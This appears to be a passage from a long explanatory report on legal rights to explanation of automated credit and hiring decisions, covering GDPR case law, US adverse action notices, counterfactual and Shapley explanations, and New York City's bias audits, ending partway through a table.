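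Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people about automated decision-making around the time it obtains their data, and Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same information later. The company must disclose that it makes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and expected consequences for the person.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The recital lists nearly the same safeguards as Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation's articles, but a recital is not a legal rule.

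### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and newspapers and public bodies repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a lender's system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A general explanation would cover the types of data the system considers and what the score is for, while an explanation of a decision would cover the facts that counted in the applicant's case and how much weight each had. They argued that the GDPR required only the general explanation, and called this a "right to be informed".

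Wachter and colleagues' best argument came from the drafting history. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in Article 22, which is binding. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a non-binding recital, and the final text put it there. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators had left the right out of Article 22 on purpose. They also argued that "the logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14 can only mean how the system works in general, because a company that gives notice when it collects data cannot explain a decision it has not yet made.

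The timing argument is weaker for Article 15, since a refused applicant can make her request after the refusal. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles based their case on the regulation's wording. They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who presumably has no technical training, and proposed judging it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to exercise her rights, such as by judging whether she has a discrimination claim. An applicant who learns only that the lender considers income and payment history can hardly contest anything, so this reading fits better with the right to contest in Article 22. It gives companies less guidance, because what a person needs to know depends on what has gone wrong in her case. Selbst and Powles accepted this and argued against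 fixing the form of an explanation in advance.

Both sides recognised that the word "solely" in Article 22 could make the right nearly worthless. A lender could avoid the article by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it, if that counted as human involvement. Europe's data protection authorities rejected this in draft guidelines in 2017, which required oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the same year, Edwards and Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* warned that an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy in any case, partly because the explanations that computer scientists had developed might not match the legal idea of an explanation. The EU's AI Act has its own right to explanation, with a different scope.

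### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Credit scoring raises a further difficulty because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other businesses scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and bases the score on how people in that group have behaved.

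A woman whom the court papers call OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, and added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

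In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Recital 71 suggests a broad meaning, which can include a calculated probability. Scoring is profiling, so the processing was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low, so the score affected OQ significantly even though the bank took the last step.

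The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could demand it from the bank, but the bank generally does not have it. The judgment closes this gap in responsibility between developer and deployer by placing the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

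A low score that leads to refusal in "almost all cases" is enough, but the court set no lower limit, so it remains unclear how strongly a recipient must rely on the score. A bank that rejects half of its low-scoring applicants after looking at their bank statements might fall outside the rule. SCHUFA would then owe an explanation to one bank's customers but not to another's for the same score, and it may not know how each bank uses the score. An agency could also encourage its clients to record some other reason for each refusal.

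The judgment also means that scoring on which lenders rely strongly is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it, which may matter more to SCHUFA. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had pointed out that the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions could be either a prohibition or only a right to object. The CJEU held that it is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anybody complains. The only possible exception the Wiesbaden court could find in German law was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires that the data be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. It also forbids scores based on addresses alone, a modest safeguard against the use of postcodes as proxies. But section 31 regulates the use of scores and not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question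 to the German judges, but noted that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if section 31 was incompatible.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

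Dun & Bradstreet had given CK little useful information, only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the administrative court in Vienna, this information showed that CK had very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her rejection. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had infringed Article 15(1)(h). That decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. SCHUFA's vague answer and Dun & Bradstreet's apparently misleading one come from disputes that reached court, so they do not establish how companies usually answer such requests.

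CK sued to have the decision enforced, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

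In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, the two kinds of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had separated. The drafting history they had cited against such a right did not prevent this ruling, because the court derived the right from the access provision and used Recital 71 only as an aid to interpretation. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand.

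The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is, so the court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself. If the score Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the one it had used to judge her, it must also explain the difference.

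The Vienna court's expert, however, had wanted the formula to check whether the company's account was true. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it did not give CK a general right to the material she would need to verify the explanation herself. She can check that the company has her age and address right, but it is for a supervisory authority or a court to determine whether the company used them as it describes.

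The ruling on trade secrets lets those bodies find out, because a company that considers some of the information secret must hand it to the authority or court. That body then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides whether she may see all of the information, part of it or a version that omits the sensitive details. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because national law may not fix the result of the weighing in advance. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judges accepted the claim of secrecy without seeing how the tool weighted its factors.

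This arrangement lets an independent body obtain the evidence, but not quickly. More than five years after a final decision in CK's favour, the case was returning to Vienna for a judge to decide what the company had to tell her. The arrangement also depends on technical help, since the Vienna court needed an expert to say what an adequate answer would contain.

### Counterfactual explanations

For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had proposed a similar idea, after the first paper denied that the GDPR required explanations at all. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells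 an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered it had her income been £45,000. The company can give this explanation without revealing the model or requiring the applicant to understand it.

To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for a slightly different applicant whom the model would accept. Let x be the real applicant's data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the score she needed. The program solves

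min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term is large when the altered applicant misses the target score. The second, d, measures how far she is from the real one. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it step by step until the altered score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

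This measure adds up the changes in all the inputs k, after dividing each change by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance between a person's value and the median value. A £5,000 change in income therefore counts for less the more incomes vary. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions that alter only one or two inputs, which are easier to put in a letter.

Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, minus 1.5 times her debts in thousands, plus 3 times her years in her present job. It lends to people who score at least 33. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and two years in her job scores 30 − 18 + 6 = 18, so she needs another 15 points. Let the MAD be £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debts and four years for time in the job. Any one of these changes would have been enough:

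| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| Debts of £2,000 instead of £12,000 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Seven years in the job instead of two | 5/4 = 1.25 |

The formula selects the third, so the lender would tell her in the letter that she would have got the loan with seven years in her job, which she can only wait for. If the lender measured distance on a population whose incomes varied more, with a MAD of £15,000, the distance for income would fall to 1.0 and the letter would mention her income instead, even though the model and the refusal would be the same.

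All three statements are true, as are others that combine smaller changes. The company can choose which to give her, and it has its own interests in that choice. If the £12,000 of debt were a clerical error and she really owed £2,000, a letter about her debts would alert her at once, but a letter about her job would give her no reason to look. She could request a copy of her data and might spot the mistake, but she would not know that it had led the company to refuse the loan.

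Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, because a single one may be too restrictive. They add that the closest may not be the most useful, since it also matters whether the person can change the fact involved. They leave how to measure distance, and which set of counterfactuals is sufficient, to the circumstances of the case and to later work. A regulator could narrow the company's discretion by requiring a counterfactual for every input that could have reversed the decision by itself. This would work for a model with three inputs, but three hundred could make the letter to the applicant very long. It would also reveal more of the model. From the table, the applicant can work out that £15,000 more income counts as much with this lender as £10,000 less debt or five more years in a job, which is the kind of weighting that SCHUFA refused to disclose.

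In the proposal's own experiments, the counterfactuals depended heavily on the distance formula. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With a simpler distance formula that ignored differences in scale, the program proposed impossible values, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. It also gave race fractional and negative values, although the data had only two categories. When they restricted race to those two categories, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race.

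A counterfactual can provide evidence of discrimination, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. CK may also learn why she was refused a phone contract without learning whether the system refuses women more often than men. Wachter and colleagues consider large-scale statistical analysis better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

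### The proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may soon change the rules that both judgments interpret. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission's version of Article 22 would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A lender would no longer have to answer the objection that automation was unnecessary because its staff could have assessed the application. The change would not in itself abolish the right to an explanation, which also covers automated decisions that the GDPR permits.

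Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them by their effect on privacy. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), describes that position as protecting business secrets while weakening data protection. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission must next agree on a single text in negotiations known as the trilogue (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until a new text takes effect, companies remain bound by Article 22 as the CJEU has interpreted it.

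## American lenders' duty to give reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the law against discrimination in lending. The duty has no exception for complicated methods, so it also applies to lenders that use machine-learning models. To give reasons, these lenders have to divide the model's score among the facts that produced it, and there is more than one way to divide it.

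### What a lender must disclose

Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, requires reasons for every "adverse action", which covers refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give her its specific principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. It cannot simply answer that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

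Congress had several purposes in requiring lenders to give applicants notices explaining a refusal, according to *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance. Lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. An applicant who learns why a lender refused her can work on her credit, or correct the mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. Congress also expected the notices to increase competition among lenders.

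The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she moved too recently. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. An American applicant therefore learns much less from the notice than the CJEU requires Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK, though she receives it routinely.

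### Reading reasons off a scorecard

These rules suit a scorecard, which awards points for each fact on the application and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 80 points and an applicant gets 60: 15 for her payment history, 20 for her time at her address and 25 for her debts. If the average applicant gets 40, 30 and 30, she fell short of the average by 25 points on payment history, 10 on time at her address and 5 on debts, and the lender's letter lists the reasons for refusal in that order.

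The commentary accepts this method. It also accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and any other method with substantially similar results. The two comparisons can rank the reasons differently, so even a lender that uses a scorecard has some choice about which reason comes first.

Subtraction works here because a poor payment history lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is on the form. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others. A low income may hardly matter for an applicant without debts but be decisive for one who owes a lot. Inputs then have no fixed point values, and there is no single figure for how much an applicant's income lowered her score.

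### The circulars and their withdrawal

Under the CFPB's 2022 circular, a lender may not use a model that is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A footnote adds that a lender using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, because they only approximate the model. The bureau thought this might be impossible for some models.

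The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) addresses the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's own sample forms. A lender may not choose the closest item on the list if the model used something else. If it refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender sees her profession as a guide to her future income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops should probably name the type of shop and not just "purchasing history". The circular cited a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint, which alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because they used pawn shops and night clubs.

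The bureau withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, which appear on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them, as the accounting firm Forvis Mazars reports in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

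Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 with the same message as the first circular. No other source corroborates this, and Liput may have misdated Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, which closely matches the description.

The withdrawal left the duty to give specific and accurate reasons in place, because that duty comes from the statute, the regulation and the commentary. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. State attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce federal consumer finance laws too, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits (NCLC, 2025). But lenders have lost a clear statement from their main regulator of what counts as specific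 enough, and applicants have lost its commitment to act on that statement. Some states are adding duties of their own. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

A lender with a complex model can use Shapley values to find its reasons for refusing an applicant. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953, in game theory, to divide a team's winnings among its members. In credit, the lender divides the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score, such as that of a typical applicant, among the model's inputs. SHAP, a widely used program, estimates these values for any model.

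The program starts with the baseline's facts and replaces them with the applicant's, one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which facts it has already replaced, so the method takes the average over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

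Here S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets to consider, so programs usually use a sample.

With only two inputs, income and debt, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.55, and the baseline scores 0.70. Replacing only the baseline income with the applicant's lowers the score to 0.50, and replacing only the debt lowers it to 0.60. Replacing both gives her actual score of 0.20.

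| Order of replacement | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
| Average | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The two contributions add up to −0.50, the gap between 0.70 and 0.20. Income accounts for more of that gap, so the lender lists income first.

The lender could compare her with people it only just approved instead of with the typical applicant, as the commentary allows for scorecards. These people have lower incomes and somewhat larger debts than the typical applicant, and score 0.55. Replacing their income with hers lowers the score to 0.45, and replacing their debt with hers lowers it to 0.30.

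| Order of replacement | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Debt now comes first because her income is close to that of people who only just got a loan, but her debts are much larger. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, and neither calculation contains an error. With two inputs the lender would probably list both reasons anyway, but with thirty inputs and room for four reasons, the baseline can determine whether a factor appears in the letter.

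### Whether the reasons can be trusted

The choice of explanation method matters as well as the choice of baseline. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

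Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying six methods, including SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. They checked, for example, what share of the five most important inputs two methods had in common, and whether both ranked the inputs in the same order. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data, which records twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods can differ more when there are more inputs, which would be a problem for lenders that use hundreds.

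The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Some of the six measure how much a very small change in an input would move the score, whereas Shapley values compare the applicant's value with a baseline. If a model treats all incomes below a certain level alike, a small rise in a low income has no effect, yet that income may account for most of the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Both results are correct, and "principal reason" could refer to either.

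Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86 per cent of their answers about how they resolved such conflicts, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. They chose a version of SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements involving it, but that does not show that SHAP is more accurate.

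*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would spare the lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still both be misleading.

This freedom of choice is more serious if the lender has something to hide. Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that no uniquely correct explanation of a model's output exists, even given only the facts the model had. A company that wants an accurate model and no complaints can therefore choose an explanation that the applicant cannot contest, without tampering with anything. Both the choice of baseline and the choice among counterfactuals give it this freedom.

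Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, went further and built models designed to deceive. For the German Credit data, they disguised a model that decided on sex alone so that explanations would point to the size of the loan payments relative to income. They tested it on the tenth of the applicants they had held back. LIME, another popular explanation method, ranked the harmless factor first for 91 per cent of these applicants. SHAP no longer ranked sex first in 85 per cent of cases, but the deception was imperfect because the disguised model made the same decision as the original only 80 per cent of the time. On the COMPAS data, similar models that relied on race fooled LIME in every case and SHAP in 84 per cent.

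These experiments show that a dishonest lender could do this, but they are not evidence that any lender has. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of deception. A simpler check is to compare the actual approval rates for men and women. A model that decides on sex alone approves one sex and refuses the other, so the comparison will expose it whatever the explanations contain.

Even an accurate and stable explanation of a model's score cannot show whether the score is right, and a better explanation method would not change this. A contribution of −0.30 would be the same if the model greatly overstated the risk that people with low incomes default, so the applicant may receive an accurate explanation of a bad decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, reports that three researchers in Germany have made this point mathematically about the most popular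 methods.

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, reached a more favourable view after tests on consumer lending. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, evaluated tools for explaining models' predictions, including products from seven companies and several open-source tools. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lenders need to identify what drives a model's predictions for a particular applicant, for groups such as minorities, and overall. The study examined when the tools could help lenders do this well enough to meet their legal duties. FinRegLab concluded that the tools are promising and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use.

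FinRegLab's finding is compatible with Bordt and Slack, because FinRegLab asked what the tools can do for a lender that wants to comply. But "promise" is a weak basis for assuming that the letters lenders send are accurate, and the CFPB has since withdrawn guidance instead of adding to it.

### Whether a partial reason is good enough

A lender could reply that an applicant needs a reason she can use, not a complete account of the model. Regulation B requires only the principal reasons, and a letter listing every interaction among thirty inputs would not help most applicants. Whether a partial reason is useful depends on which of Congress's purposes it has to serve.

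The duty to give reasons is most useful for exposing mistakes, because the letter only has to mention the wrong entry, whether it is listed first or second. When a decision uses many inputs, though, there is a real risk that the letter will leave that entry out.

The letter is less reliable as advice on how to get a loan. The version that puts debt first could lead the applicant to cut her debts to the level of people who only just got a loan, but she would then score 0.45 and be refused again. Even cutting them to the typical applicant's level would bring her only to 0.50. Raising her income to the typical applicant's level would bring her to 0.60 and get her the loan. Debt was a true reason for the refusal, and the largest by a permitted comparison, but it was the wrong thing for her to work on. A counterfactual explanation would have avoided this problem because it starts from changes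 that would reverse the decision.

The letters may still deter discrimination, because a lender that must write "your profession" has to consider how that will look to a court. But this depends on the lender's honesty, and a single letter, like a single counterfactual, cannot reveal a pattern of discrimination. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions (PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). When they do, a letter that gives "employment history" as the reason would still be accurate. Only a comparison of results across groups would reveal the discrimination, and since July 2026 Regulation B no longer recognises claims of disparate impact (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

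A regulator could make the reasons easier to check by prescribing the baseline and requiring lenders to keep the model and the calculation behind each letter. An examiner could then set the factors named in a letter to their baseline values, run the application again and see whether the lender would have approved it. In the example, resetting both income and debt to the typical applicant's values raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, so a letter that named both would pass, while one that named only debt would fail. The CFPB's 2022 footnote required lenders to validate their explanations but prescribed no test. PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is now giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, which could include a test of this kind.

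## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Comparing results across groups can reveal a pattern of discrimination that refusal letters cannot. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the results for different groups every year, and to publish the figures. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

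### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates. Employers may use such a tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit results on their website, with the date they began using the tool.

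Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

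Most employers license these tools from vendors, who train and maintain the models. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that one has taken place.

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer, but the city does not approve or license auditors. One commenter on the draft rules, published with DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, objected that auditors are businesses too and may favour large clients.

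### Which tools count

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, that could include any score a recruiter takes seriously. The department's final rules narrowed the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgement.

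Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total mark, half from the tool and half from a recruiter's reading of the CV. The tool does not outweigh the recruiter, so the employer needs no audit unless it lets the tool overrule the recruiter. If the tool's share rose to 51 per cent, the employer would need one. Weight is also a poor measure of influence. If recruiters give nearly every CV a similar mark, the tool will largely determine the ranking even with half the weight.

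Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with the same model can have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives its output. Applicants cannot see that weighting. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the law's definition of covered tools. The research also linked lobbying to the law's neglect of age, disability and pregnancy; the audits have to cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

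### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

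This is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines from 1978. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer just meets the threshold with 40 women selected, but with 39 the ratio falls to 0.78. In groups of this size, though, even a tool that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap of 11 or more about one time in eight, so a single ratio just below 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool treats them differently.

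Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. The auditor then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's scoring rate to get an impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers don't set their cutoffs at the median. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 from the first group and 5 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the auditor would not have to report it.

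The auditor must calculate ratios for men and women, for each race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The auditor may exclude from these ratios any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure and publish disparities but not to reduce them, however large they are. According to DCWP guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include an example calculation for an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer with these results could post them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

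### Employers that publish nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These numbers suggest widespread noncompliance but do not prove it. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may also be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. Some employers may have sent their notices by email, hidden the documents in an obscure part of the website, or held back an audit on legal advice. An outsider cannot tell the lawful reasons from the unlawful ones. Wright and colleagues use the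 term "null compliance" for this situation, where a missing audit is not evidence of a breach because nobody outside the company knows whether the law applies to it.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer above it that its tool was not covered.

Employers have good reason to interpret the law narrowly. The maximum fine for using one tool unlawfully all year is $1,500 a day, or $547,500. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help a plaintiff bring one. No federal rule protects an employer that voluntarily discloses a bad result. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many, if not most, of the available tools have ratios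 below 0.8.

The published figures look much better. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the search began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. One would expect few low ratios if employers publish mainly favourable audits, though better tools could also explain the result.

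### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure conflicts less than it appears to with the nine low ratios out of 386, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if even one is low. All the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

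Many reports lacked basic facts. In 86 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. In 62 per cent, they could not identify the job the tool was used for. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier report.

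Missing demographic data is a bigger problem for the ratios themselves. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports only their number. Some applicants were left out in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several, more were left out than included.

To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates that each group could have had. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and a further x applicants did not state their group, its true selection rate lies within

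s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit is the result if all the missing applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the result if they all belonged to the group and advanced.

Suppose an audit reports that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.90, comfortably above the line. Here is what the 50 could do to it:

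| Who the 50 were | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| 25 men, of whom 15 advanced, and 25 women, of whom 5 advanced | 65 of 125 | 50 of 125 | 0.77 |
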